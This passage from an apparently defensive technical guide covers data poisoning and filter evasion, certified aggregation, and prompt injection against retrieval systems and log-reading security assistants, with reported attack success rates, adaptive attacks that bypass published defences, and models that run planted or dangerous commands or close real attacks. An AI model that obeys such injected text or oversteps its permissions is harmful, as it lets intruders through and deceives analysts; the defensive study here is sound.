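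The guarantee holds only if the dataset is large enough for the training loss to reflect the loss on new data, and if the filter keeps the honest records that the model needs. Training must also find the best-fitting model, which is realistic for simple models but not for large neural networks. This form of the limit also assumes that the attacker cannot move the filter, but an attacker can do so if the program calculates the filter's averages from data that already includes poison. The limit can also be too high to be useful. In the example, it would be 0.70 if the filter let through records with a loss of 20.

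The same three researchers then showed how badly common filters can fail. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five kinds:

- two that measure the distance from the average of a record's class, in all directions or only along the line between the two classes
- one that removes records a first model fits badly
- one that removes records that don't follow the main patterns of variation in the data
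- one that removes records far from their nearest neighbours

The filters stopped every existing attack the researchers tried, but new attacks designed to evade them got through. Adding 3 per cent of false records raised the error rate of a spam classifier from 3 to 24 per cent and that of a film-review classifier from 12 to 29 per cent.

Koh and colleagues explain that these filters suit anomalies that arise independently, such as random sensor errors, but an attacker can coordinate false records. A record with no close neighbours looks strange, but a group of false records are one another's neighbours, so each looks normal. Filters based on class averages are harder to evade this way. The researchers searched for the most harmful records that those filters would still accept.

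The attacker in these tests had large advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the test data and the defender's method, and the models were simple linear classifiers. A real attacker would know less and might do less damage. Still, the results settle part of the dispute, because attackers who planned for the filters defeated them, even though the same filters stopped attacks that didn't take them into account.

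Filters can also discard useful data when there is no attack. Dropping the strangest 5 per cent of takeovers would remove ten of the month's 200, and those ten might be the only examples of a new method.

### Newer defences

An attacker may have to fool more than one system at once. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies a malware classifier that works alongside a drift detector. The detector selects the 500 programs least like the training data for analysts to inspect. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the malware harmless and the detector leaves it out of the 500.

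Adding more poison sometimes made the attack less successful, because the poisoned samples that helped malware fool the classifier also made the malware easier for one of the detectors to detect. That detector compresses each program into a few numbers and measures how far it is from the typical harmless program. When the attacker added many different poisoned samples, the detector could not fit them all near that typical program and learned to place them further away, where they looked suspicious.

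The result gives some support for relying on monitoring, but it applies to only two detectors, and the attacker could use fewer samples. The analysts also had a lot to inspect, since 500 programs were about 8 per cent of the month's total in one of the datasets.

*Phantom Transfer* found that poisoning can survive defences that examine the training data. Simple statistics about the resulting models did not help much either. GPT-4.1's replies averaged 33 characters after fine-tuning on poisoned data and 32 after fine-tuning on clean data. Gemma-3's replies averaged 33 and 42 characters, respectively, but a defender could notice that difference only with a clean version for comparison.

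Some defences therefore test the finished model. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a test for users who download a summarisation model and never see its training data. The test makes small changes to a document's opening sentences without changing their meaning. These changes make a poisoned model's summaries much worse but affect a clean model's less. This works for poison that affects how the model summarises in general, but it might miss a backdoor that needs a particular trigger. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that defences applied after training generally need access to the model's internals and a small set of clean data.

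### Limiting the influence of any one source

Another approach does not try to recognise poison. It limits how much a few records can change, whatever they contain. One such method, deep partition aggregation, works as follows with nine models:

1. A program computes a hash of each training record and uses it to put the record in one of nine groups.
2. Engineers train a separate model on each group.
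3. The nine models vote on every new sign-in, and the majority decides.

Each record goes into exactly one group, so adding or deleting one record can change at most one vote. Suppose seven models vote "takeover" and two vote "honest". Two false records can change the result to five against four at worst, and the answer is still "takeover". A third could make it four against five. In general, if the winning answer has *n*₁ votes and the other has *n*₂, the result is safe as long as:

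number of records added or deleted < (*n*₁ − *n*₂) / 2

For a vote of seven against two, the limit is (7 − 2) / 2 = 2.5, so the answer is certified against any two records, even if an attacker makes them look normal. A vote of five against four has a limit of 0.5, so its answer isn't certified against even one.

Two records are very few, but the company can group the records by source instead. If it had nine sign-in servers and trained one model on each server's records, an intruder who controlled two servers could not overturn a seven-to-two vote among the models, even with a million false records.

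This protection weakens the nine models, because each learns from only about 22 of the month's 200 takeovers, and weaker models agree less often. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reduces this problem by letting the groups overlap in a controlled way. The method is still far from practical for large language models. To certify one answer against 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need at least 501 models that all agreed, each trained on about a five-hundredth of the text.

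The NSA also recommends combining several models because poison may affect only some of them. That is true only if the models learn from separate data. Nine models trained on the same poisoned file can all learn the same backdoor and vote for the same wrong answer.

### Evidence from outside the data

To find the cause of a change, investigators can use records of what happened around the feed.

| Evidence | Fault | Drift | Attack |
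|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Begins with an update, outage or configuration change | Follows a change in staff, customers or equipment, often over months | Sudden or slow; may follow a stolen password or come just before retraining |
| Spread across sources | Affects everything that passed through one program or software version | Independent sources show the same change | Affects only the sources the attacker can reach, and others disagree |
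| Access records | A known engineer made a planned change, or nobody changed anything | Nothing unusual | An unfamiliar sign-in, an edit nobody requested, or deleted logs |
| Provenance | Valid signatures, perhaps with a new software version | Valid signatures and the usual history | A failed hash, an unknown contributor or a gap in the history; valid if the attacker controls the source |
| Who gains | Usually nobody | Usually nobody, and the business can explain the change | The change makes a particular account, file or product look harmless |

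Suppose the phone share of sign-ins rises overnight from 30 to 33 per cent, an extra 3,000 phone sign-ins a day. If the rise appears on each server just after that server is updated, and laptop sign-ins fall by the same amount, the update is probably mislabelling laptops as phones. If the company gave out phones on Monday and its list of registered devices has grown to match, the cause is drift, even though the change was abrupt.

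Now suppose the extra sign-ins come from a single server, the list of devices has not grown, and somebody used an administrator's account to change that server's settings on Sunday night. Most of the new records belong to three accounts that can approve payments. All the records have valid signatures, which prove only that they came from this server. Together, these facts point strongly to an attack, though each could have an innocent explanation.

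A few independent facts of this kind can make an attack the more likely explanation. In a rough calculation with two attacks among 60 changes, the odds that any one change is an attack start at 1 to 29. If three independent facts are each ten times as common in attacks as in innocent changes, the odds rise to 1,000 to 29, or about 34 to 1. In the earlier example, knowing only that the change was abrupt at most doubled the odds.

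The multiplication is valid only if the facts are independent. An intruder with an administrator's account might delete the access records, alter the device list and sign false data all at once. The company should therefore keep access records and device lists in systems that the administrators of the sign-in servers cannot change.

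## Checking text that language models read and act on

An intruder who can't edit the company's device list may still be able to write text into its logs. Many systems let people name their own phones and laptops, and the sign-in server copies that name into each sign-in record. If the SOC gives its analysts a language model that reads these records, explains alerts and closes the ones that look false, the device name becomes part of the input the model uses to classify a sign-in as a takeover or a false alarm.

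A schema can require a device's name to be text, but almost any text will pass. The name could be "Anna's phone", or it could be an instruction to the assistant to close the alert. Either would reach the model as plain text, just as its operator's instructions do.

### Retrieval-augmented generation and prompt injection

Language models often answer questions from documents that were not in their training data. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a store of documents and gives the model the most relevant ones along with the question. The search uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *CleanBase*). The program picks, say, the five documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. The company's assistant might retrieve notes on past incidents this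 way.

Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a model will read as data, so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user. Knowledge poisoning is a related attack that plants false facts for the model to repeat. A document planted in a document store takes effect as soon as the program retrieves it, whereas poisoned training documents have no effect until somebody trains a model on them.

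Attackers can reach logs in the same way. The security company Tenable found that Google's Gemini Cloud Assist, which explains logs to cloud customers, was vulnerable to this kind of injection. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker only had to send the target organisation a specially written request, which its systems then logged. Tenable's *The Trifecta* reports that Google has fixed the weakness.

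Document stores also have problems that no attacker caused. *RAGStress* (2026) lists outdated facts that still read fluently, wrong digits from typing or scanning, old versions that nobody removed, and sources that contradict each other.

Engineers disagree about where to put the main defence. Some want to check text before the model reads it, so that hostile documents never reach it. Others expect every scanner to miss some attacks, so they limit what the model can do after it reads hostile text.

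### Source lists and change detection

The simplest check is a list of permitted sources. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) notes that many RAG systems use a fixed collection that few people can edit and whose sources are known in advance. An assistant that searches the open web lacks this protection, because attackers can post on sites it reads.

Signed records of origin also fail against an insider with a valid key, according to earlier work cited in *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026). The sign-in log would pass both checks because it comes from the company's own server, but whoever signs in supplies the device name inside it. The company therefore has to decide how far to trust each field, as well as each source.

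Change detection covers documents already in the store. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes an assistant for scientists who submit protein structures to a public archive. A program hashes the source documents and rebuilds the store if any of them has changed. This keeps the answers current, but the program accepts the new text whatever it contains. For security, somebody would also have to check what changed and who changed it.

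*LiveVectorLake* (2026) proposes keeping every version of each document. If the assistant wrongly closed an alert in March, investigators could then find out what it might have read at the time.

### Searching for groups of similar documents

Attackers often plant several documents on the same point, so that the search returns more than one of them. CleanBase looks for such groups in the whole store before anyone uses it:

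1. It computes an embedding for every document and links each document to its nearest neighbours.
2. It keeps only unusually strong links, those with a similarity above *μ* + *z* × *σ*. Here *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of a sample of links, and *z* sets how strict the check is.
3. It removes every group of three or more documents that all have links to one another.

On one set of questions, the check reduced the success rate of a known attack from 97 to 6 per cent. Jin and colleagues also tried attacks with fewer or less similar documents. Some of these largely evaded the check, but they misled the model less often.

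Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, run a similar search each time a user asks a question. Their program retrieves ten documents instead of five, drops near-copies and sorts the rest into groups. It then gives each group of at least three documents a score:

suspicion = relevance to the question × log(size + 1) / (spread + *ε*)

The spread is the average distance of the documents from the centre of their group, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The program removes the group with the highest score. With five planted documents per question, it removed 87 to 100 per cent of them and at most 10 per cent of the clean ones. Against an attacker who knew the method and used its feedback, it removed 72 per cent of the planted documents. The attack succeeded on 23 per cent of questions, compared with 77 per cent without the defence.

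The program removes its top-scoring group even when nobody has attacked. When several clean documents made the same point in different words, it removed 36 per cent of them, and 72 per cent of answers were correct instead of 90 per cent. The company's store could easily contain five incident notes that describe the same password-reset procedure.

Agreement between documents in the store is a warning sign if one person wrote them all, even though agreement between sources can make a picture from the web more trustworthy. It is often impossible to tell from the text alone whether one person wrote them, so a cluster search works better if the store also records who supplied each document.

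Combining several checks doesn't necessarily help. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a three-layer defence that cut an attack's success rate from 79 to 1 per cent. After two small changes to the format of the planted documents, the attack succeeded 62 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 56 per cent it achieved with no defence. The paper explains that checks that all reason about the same retrieved documents tend to fail together.

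Other searches look for documents that are far from the average embedding or contain many rare words. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) points out that words such as "bypass" and "injection" are rare in general collections but common in security documents, so a rare-word check is less useful in a security operations center.

A low attack success rate can also hide damage done by the defence. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without an attack, and with and without a defence. Existing defences stopped some attacks but caused some wrong answers of the kind the attacker wanted.

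### Classifiers for embedded instructions

A classifier estimates the chance that text contains an injected instruction, and a program blocks the text if the estimate is above a threshold. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested two released classifiers, ProtectAI v2 and Deepset v2, and also asked a general language model to judge the text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, tested 16 models on 18,350 web pages, half of which contained an injection. Each page with an injection had a copy without it, so a model could not score well just by recognising suspicious topics. They also trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard.

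The detection rates for web pages in the table follow from the accuracy and false-alarm rates that Chen and colleagues published.

| Detector | Text | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | Injections in documents and other data | 8% | 4.2% |
| Deepset v2 | Mixed malicious prompts | 99.8% | 82.4% |
| Language model as judge, depending on the wording of its prompt | Injections in documents and other data | 11% to 93% | 1.4% to 18.9% |
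| GPT-6 Astra | Web pages (HTML) | 97% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Web pages (HTML) | 80% | 4.0% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Web pages (HTML) | 98% | 1.4% |

BrowseSafe-Guard has the best results, but its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages. Chen and colleagues also had three strong models vote twice each on whether a page contained an injection, and kept the page only if at least four of the six votes were yes. The collection therefore leaves out some of the hardest cases, the injections that those models can't recognise, and the detection rates are probably higher than they would be in real use.

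Even with a false-alarm rate of 1.4 per cent, scanning all 100,000 daily sign-ins would wrongly flag about 1,400 device names a day. The assistant reads only the 1,009 or so sign-ins that the takeover model flags, and scanning just those would produce about 14 false alarms.

Lowering a classifier's threshold may not catch the attacks it misses. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set thresholds for three released classifiers on ordinary prompts, then tested the classifiers on other kinds of text. They missed between 1 and 97 per cent of attacks, depending on the classifier and the text. On average, they rated the missed attacks at least 99 per cent likely to be safe, so a threshold low enough to catch most of them would probably also block a great deal of harmless text. Biswas found that the classifiers responded more to harmful wording than to instructions inside a document.

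Log text is especially difficult to check. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) hid 32 instructions in realistic cloud logs. Microsoft's and ProtectAI's scanners each detected one, and Google's detected none. All three detected the same instructions once Shah removed the surrounding log format. Amazon's scanner did not inspect text that an assistant fetched with its tools.

Attackers can also revise their text until it works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, bypassed 12 published defences this way, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. When Chen and colleagues attacked seven web-browsing assistants directly, the original injections succeeded on 0.5 to 4 per cent of tasks. After a program revised them for up to 64 attempts, using feedback from the assistant, they succeeded on 31 to 95 per cent. An intruder who can't see how the SOC's assistant responds would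 probably do worse.

*MINE* (2026) reports better results for a filter that removes passages irrelevant to the user's question. An attacker who knew the method succeeded 4.8 per cent of the time on short documents and 23.2 per cent on long ones. The test used one attack, which the researchers designed themselves, so a determined outsider might succeed more often. Two rival defences also kept attack success low, but only by discarding so much text that the model correctly answered fewer than 10 per cent of the questions on short documents.

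### Limiting what the model can do

A model can flag an injection as an attack and still follow it. Chen and colleagues gave each model the same pages twice, once to classify and once during a task. In 74 per cent of the cases in which a model followed an injection during the task, it had flagged the same page as an attack when classifying it.

This is a strong reason to restrict the model's powers, however good the scanner is. Shah recommends three restrictions:

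- give the assistant only the tools it needs, such as permission to read logs but not to change accounts
- require a person to confirm any change
- have a separate program check each proposed command and block dangerous ones

The first does not depend on recognising the attack. An assistant with no tool for resetting passwords can't reset one, whatever it reads.

Telling a model to be careful is less reliable. When Shah allowed eight models to fix problems, the share of trials in which they ran the planted command exactly as written ranged from 0 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86 per cent (Llama 3.3 70B). When Shah told them only to investigate and report, seven ran it in 2 per cent of trials or fewer, but Llama still ran it in 30 per cent.

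Restrictions also prevent accidents. When it had permission to fix problems, Llama ran a dangerous command in 44 per cent of trials on logs that contained no attack. Some of these logs described already completed repairs.

Limiting what a model can do doesn't stop it from giving a false answer. The revised attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 41 per cent of tasks where the attacker only wanted a different answer, and in 8 per cent of those where the attacker wanted to change something, such as a file or a message. An analyst who relies on a misleading summary may fail to act against an intruder, even if the assistant that wrote it had no power to act.

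### Language models as validators

Language models can also help to check data, including values that are well formed but wrong. *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (Glock, Wöß and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Austrian postal service. Linz and Lienz are both real cities, so an address with the wrong one passes a format check, and the delivery fails. A language model may have enough information about Austria to detect that the postcode belongs to the other city.

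Glock and colleagues show a language model a record with an error and ask it to write rules that would catch the error in future. This avoids asking the model about every record, which would be expensive and could expose personal data. One filter removes rules that don't run, and another removes those that miss the original error or flag correct values. A third measures how many similar errors each rule catches, but it removed nothing because the researchers set no minimum. The last filter removes duplicate rules.

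Across five datasets, the rules had an average F1 score of 0.66 for finding the errors that prompted them. The score was 0.87 for values with unwanted extra text but only 0.4 for contradictions between fields, such as a city and a postcode that don't match. The method is therefore weakest on errors where a model's general knowledge should help most. Telling the model which field was wrong and what type of error it contained raised the average score by 0.33. Together, the rules that raised no false alarms on test data still caught at least half of the faulty records in four of the five datasets.

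*Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) also has a model write rules, and its results vary just as widely. The rules scored 1.00 on a table of beers and 0.17 on a table of water-quality measurements.

A language model can also label examples to train a smaller error detector. *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026), a survey, describes a system that groups similar values and has a language model label a few from each group. The system copies those labels to nearby values, adds invented errors such as an age of 999, and trains a small classifier on the result. If the language model labels a value wrongly, the classifier learns the mistake.

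With either method, the language model doesn't have to read the live feed. Approved rules run as ordinary programs, so an instruction in a new device name can't change what they do. But the model does read the examples, and an attacker may have written some of them, so an engineer should review the rules before they run.

### The assistant that reads sign-in logs

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested a security operations centre assistant using GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, on logs in which the attacker controlled some fields. Plain commands to ignore its instructions never made the assistant label an attack harmless, but false claims of authority made it do so for 68 per cent of malicious records. Marking the fields as untrusted data reduced that rate to 15 per cent.

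Summaries were easier to manipulate. Text that imitated the log's structure corrupted 96 per cent of them, and 38 per cent even when the model had to choose from fixed templates. Without the templates, most corrupted summaries left out the attack or played it down, and none explicitly labelled it harmless, so a program that searched only for wrong labels would have missed them. Averaged over all tasks and types of attack, including some that hardly ever worked, the success rate fell from 26.6 per cent with no defence to 11.8 per cent with the best one.

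Canale found that newer models mostly ignored planted instructions but were misled by cover stories, which are plausible explanations that an attacker writes into fields they control. These stories contain no embedded instructions for a classifier to detect. Canale let an attacking program revise its stories after seeing each verdict. Of the attacks that the assistant would otherwise have passed on, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite closed 56 per cent within eight attempts, and Gemini 4 closed 17 per cent within four.

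Both models also made serious mistakes when nobody was trying to fool them. They removed about 90 per cent of false alarms from the analysts' queue, but also 31 to 44 per cent of the attacks that earlier stages had detected. At those rates, the company's assistant would close about 900 of the day's 1,000 false alarms and three or four of the nine takeovers that the first model had caught.

Canale therefore put a fixed policy in front of the assistant. Alerts with a risk score of at least 0.9 go straight to analysts, as do some rare and severe signals. The assistant may close any other alert only if it states a confidence of at least 0.9. In three simulated periods, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's decisions. Gemini 4 missed none of the other 25 and reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three further periods it missed four of 23, so the policy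 limits the damage but does not make the model's decisions safe. An attacker revising cover stories against this system hid none of the seven attacks targeted, but seven is too few to establish a low failure rate.

If the company saw the same proportions, about seven of its nine detected takeovers would reach an analyst regardless of what the assistant read. The analysts would have about 330 false alarms a day instead of 100. That is a lot of extra work, but without it, a model that is misled by cover stories would decide on every takeover.

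The company can also keep most user-written text away from the assistant. A program could replace each device name with the device's number in the company's register, or with "unregistered", and keep the original for analysts. If the assistant needs the names, for example to notice that one device has signed in to several accounts, a declared rule could limit them to 30 letters, digits and hyphens. That leaves little room for instructions, but a short name can still make a device appear to belong to the IT department. The assistant should therefore check the register to confirm this before it closes the alert.

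## What to do when a check fails, and who decides

An alert about an "IT department laptop" that is missing from the register can go to an analyst, who can check it in a few minutes. The decision is harder when a check fails for a batch of 100,000 sign-ins. The company must decide whether to use data that may be wrong or do without data that may be right, often before anyone knows the cause.

### Four possible responses

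The company can block the whole batch, so that no program uses it until somebody has investigated. This makes sense when the fault may affect every record, as with a change from kilometres to miles, or when a signature fails and nobody can tell which records to trust. But attackers can exploit blocking. If a single forbidden device type blocks a batch, anyone who can get such a value into the log can stop the feed.

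Quarantine limits the loss because the company sets aside only the records that fail and uses the rest. If 500 of 100,000 sign-ins have no device type, the model still gets the other 99,500. However, the 500 are unlikely to be a random sample. They may all come from the remote-access gateway, or an intruder may have sent a malformed record to avoid being scored. Quarantined sign-ins therefore need some other check, such as asking the person for a second proof of identity.

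The company can also keep using the last-known-good version, which is the most recent data file or model that passed its checks and worked. This suits things that change slowly, such as the model itself or the register of devices, but not a record of events, because last Tuesday's sign-ins can't replace this Tuesday's. The old version also gets worse with time, so the company has to choose between a stale version and a broken one, as Meta's engineers do with their models.

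Finally, the company can pass the batch with a warning. This is reasonable when the alarm is probably false or the possible damage is small, and marking the batch lets engineers exclude it from training later. But people may stop reading the warnings, as they did at Meta.

### When to block

The choice between blocking and passing depends on how likely the alarm is to be true and on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is true, *G* the cost of blocking good data and *B* the cost of passing bad data. Passing the batch costs *B* if the data is bad, so its average cost is *p* × *B*. Blocking costs *G* if the data is good, so its average cost is (1 − *p*) × *G*. Blocking is cheaper when:

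*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *G*

which is the same as:

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *B*)

Suppose that retraining the takeover model a day late does 1 unit of harm, and that training it on bad data does 10, because the faulty model stays in use until somebody notices. The threshold for blocking the data is then a 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9 per cent, chance that the alarm is true. If the chance is 20 per cent, passing the data does 0.2 × 10 = 2 units of harm on average, and blocking it does 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The company should block the data, even though four out of five such alarms are false.

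The company can estimate *p* as the precision of its past alarms. Suppose the band on the number of sign-ins raises an alarm on eight public holidays a year, on 0.7 ordinary weekdays by chance, and on two days when records are missing. Then *p* is 2 / 10.7, or 19 per cent, and the rule would block every batch that raises an alarm, including all eight holidays. The company can do much better with a calendar of public holidays. On a holiday the alarm would sound whether or not records were missing, so the chance that they are missing is under 1 per cent and the batch can pass. When an alarm sounds on any other day, *p* is 2 / 2.7, or about 74 per cent.

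Nobody will know the costs exactly, but a rough estimate is often enough. If bad data costs between 5 and 50 times as much as a delay, the threshold is between 2 and 17 per cent, and an alarm with a *p* of 74 per cent is well above that range.

In this rule, *B* should include only the damage that blocking would prevent. If the company withholds all sign-ins from the model during live scoring, it misses the nine takeovers a day that the model normally catches. If it passes the sign-ins with distances in miles, the model might still catch seven. Passing the bad data is then better than blocking it, even if the company is certain the alarm is correct. The same alarm can therefore justify blocking a training batch while live scoring continues with a warning.

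A good fallback lowers the threshold. If yesterday's device register is almost as useful as today's, refusing a good new one might do only 0.1 units of harm, and the threshold falls to 0.1 / 10.1, or 1 per cent. The company can then act on quite weak alarms. The harm grows as the fallback ages. If ten days without new training data do 10 units of harm, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. A block should therefore have a date by which somebody must review it.

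### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Cloudflare carries web traffic for other organisations and filters out attacks. On 18 November 2025, much of its network stopped working because of a bad input file for a machine-learning model. A check detected that the file was too large, but nobody had programmed a sensible response.

Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day. Its Bot Management product uses a model to score every request for signs that a program sent it rather than a person. The model reads a file that lists its features. A database query built a new version of this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each version to its whole network so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bots.

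At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions in that database for finer control over access. Until then, a user who listed a table's columns saw only those in a database called "default". Afterwards, the user also saw the columns of the underlying tables, which are in a second database called "r0". The query that built the feature file looked up columns by table name without specifying the database, so it began to return duplicate columns, and the file contained duplicate features.

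The proxy, the program that handles each request, reserves memory for at most 200 features, well above the roughly 60 the model used. The bad file contained more than 200. Cloudflare writes that the number of rows more than doubled, but twice 60 is only 120, so this does not fully explain the increase.

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of the proxy to a new one, and the two versions failed differently. The new version detected that the file exceeded the limit, but its code assumed this error would never occur, so it crashed and visitors to customers' sites got error pages. The old version kept running without errors but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers with rules to block bots blocked many legitimate visitors. Customers who did not use the scores noticed nothing. A separate value for "no score available" would have let each customer choose how to handle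 traffic without a score.

The network also kept recovering and failing again, because Cloudflare was introducing the new permissions to one part of the database cluster at a time. The query produced a bad file if it ran on a part with the new permissions and a good file otherwise, so every five minutes the network could receive either one. Once every part had the new permissions, all the files were bad and the network stayed down.

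This pattern is unusual for an internal error, so the engineers suspected an attack. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page also went down, although it runs on another company's infrastructure. Some of the engineers thought an attacker was targeting both.

The first errors reached customers at 11:28, and an automated test detected them at 11:31. The engineers began investigating a minute later, but at first they focused on a storage service that was failing only because the proxy was. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the cause and were working to restore an earlier version. They stopped new files from being produced at 14:24 and had a good file across the network by 14:30. The last affected services recovered at 17:06.

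Detecting the problem took three minutes, finding the cause took about two hours, and restoring an old file took most of another hour. A proxy that kept its previous file whenever a new one failed the size check would have worked throughout.

A simple declared rule could also have stopped the file before it left the database. Deequ's uniqueness metric would have fallen from 1 to 0 if every feature name appeared twice. Cloudflare had not treated the file as needing such checks, because its own systems produced it. One of the first remedies it announced was to check its own configuration files as strictly as data from users.

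### What Cloudflare changed

Less than three weeks later, on 5 December, Cloudflare had a second outage. For about 25 minutes, it failed to serve traffic for 28 per cent of the applications behind its network (Cloudflare, *Code Orange*, 2025). InfoQ (2026) traces both outages to configuration changes that spread across the whole network almost instantly. Cloudflare already released new software in stages, but not all of its configuration files.

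In May 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished the work that would have prevented both outages. A new system called Snapstone packages a configuration change, releases it gradually while monitoring network health, and automatically restores the old version if something goes wrong. It covers data files like the one that caused the November outage.

Each service must now also have a planned response to input it cannot read. The service first tries to keep the last good configuration, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If there is none, it either fails open, letting traffic through with reduced functions, or fails closed, stopping the traffic. Bot Management fails open because Cloudflare considers unfiltered traffic much better than an outage.

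That choice would be riskier for a service that controls access. During the November outage, most people who tried to sign in through Cloudflare Access, which protects companies' internal applications, got an error page. This locked out legitimate users but did not let anyone in unchecked. If the takeover model in the running example stops working, the company can take a middle course and have the sign-in page ask everyone for a second proof of identity until the model works again.

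Engineers can restore a last-known-good file only if they can reach the system that distributes it. Cloudflare also found that its own security products could lock its engineers out during an outage, because the engineers used those products to reach the systems they had to repair. Only a handful of people had emergency access. The company then set up backup access for 18 important services and practised using it with more than 200 staff in April 2026.

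Automating manual work also carries risks. In February 2026, another Cloudflare outage began with a change made under the same programme. Engineers had tried to automate the removal of customers' address ranges from a service, which staff had done by hand.

### CrowdStrike's faulty content file

On 19 July 2024, sixteen months before the Cloudflare outage, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a file that crashed its customers' Windows computers. The file went to the Falcon sensor, a program that runs on each computer and monitors it for attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file held behavioural rules, which are separate from the sensor's machine-learning models. The case is still a useful comparison because the file was data that a detection system read and acted on, and it had passed validation.

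The file contained patterns for the sensor to compare with activity on the computer. The definition file for this type of pattern listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never looked up the missing value.

One of two new patterns released on 19 July required a specific value in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's validator passed the pattern because the definition file allowed 21 fields. The sensor then tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list and crashed. Part of the sensor runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, so the whole computer crashed too.

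CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases for this type of pattern missed the problem because they all used a wildcard in the 21st field. A stress test also missed it because it used a pattern designed to match any value. CrowdStrike did not stress-test later patterns because it relied on the validator and on the success of earlier patterns.

Cloudflare's check caught the bad file, but the response was wrong. The check at CrowdStrike passed its bad file because it compared the file with the definition, not with the program that would read it. A schema check on the sign-in feed has the same weakness if engineers update the schema but forget to update the transformation program. They can fix this by running a sample of each new file or batch through the real program before release, as CrowdStrike now does with every new pattern.

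Ten days after the release, the number of Windows sensors online was back to about 99 per cent of its level the week before the incident. CrowdStrike added a check inside the sensor that stops it from reading past the end of the list. It also began releasing new patterns in stages and gave customers more control over when they receive them.

### Staged release and automatic return

Both companies decided to release files in stages, because this can limit the damage from a fault that nobody anticipated. The process works as follows:

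1. A program sends the new file or model to a small share of machines and leaves the old version on the rest.
2. It waits while it compares crashes, errors and results on the two groups.
3. If the new version does no worse, the program sends it to a larger share and waits again.
4. If the new version does worse, the program puts the old one back without waiting for a person.

The first group to receive a change should be one where a failure does little harm. Cloudflare has divided one of its services so that changes reach non-paying customers before anyone else.

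Suppose the company in the running example has nine sign-in servers and tries a new takeover model on one of them. That server handles about 11,000 sign-ins a weekday, and the old model would flag about 112 of them, or about 11 an hour over a ten-hour day. The engineers will know within minutes if the new model crashes, and within an hour or so if it flags nothing.

Staged release works well for sudden, visible failures, like those at Cloudflare and CrowdStrike. The trial will reveal very little if the new model flags the usual number of sign-ins but misses takeovers, because the server gets about one takeover a day and measuring the model's recall would take weeks. Staged release also does not protect against a backdoor that stays hidden until an attacker uses the trigger.

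Waiting also has drawbacks. Cloudflare sent out its feature file quickly because attackers change their methods quickly. Three stages of ten minutes each would delay a new file by half an hour, during which most of the network would use the old one. This delay usually does little harm. But a new file arrives every five minutes, so several releases would be under way at once, and the system would have to record which version each machine is using.

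Automatically returning to an old version works only if that version is still usable. The company would need to keep the old model together with the matching transformation program, because a model trained on kilometres won't work correctly if the program now produces miles. The old version must also already be on the machine that needs it, because a computer that crashes while starting may not be able to download a replacement.

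The last version thought to be good may also be bad. If an attacker poisoned the training data three months ago, last month's model was trained on the same poisoned data, even though it passed its checks and seemed to work. The company should therefore keep several older models and a record of the batches each one was trained on.

### Who owns the alarm

An automatic response only gains time, and somebody still has to find the cause. The team that maintains the feed can repair a fault at its source, but it may not know how much the model depends on a particular field. The model team knows that, but often cannot change the source. The SOC has the access records needed to recognise an attack and experience handling incidents. But its analysts already get about 1,000 false alarms a day from the takeover model, and most data alarms have nothing to do with attacks.

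Responsibility is unsettled between organisations as well as within them. A workshop held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, brought together more than 400 people in May 2026 to discuss incidents involving AI. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as a subject for future work. (NIST now often writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where it used to write "AI".)

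Within a company, each alarm can have one owner, who stays responsible for it until someone else accepts it. The type of check can determine the first owner. The data team gets broken rules and unusual batch metrics, the model team gets changes in the model's predictions, and the security operations center (SOC) gets failed signature checks and log sources that have stopped sending data.

Whether to block a batch is a separate decision, because the consequences don't fall on any one of the three teams alone. Blocking a batch inconveniences the model team, while missing an account takeover harms the whole company. The manager responsible for the sign-in service should therefore decide in advance how much weight to give each harm, so that a program can apply the resulting threshold at night. The engineer on duty can overrule the program but has to record the reason.

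Data that fails a signature check needs a stricter rule. Releasing it should require approval from a second person, preferably from the SOC, because otherwise an intruder with one engineer's password could release it.

### One alarm from trigger to closure

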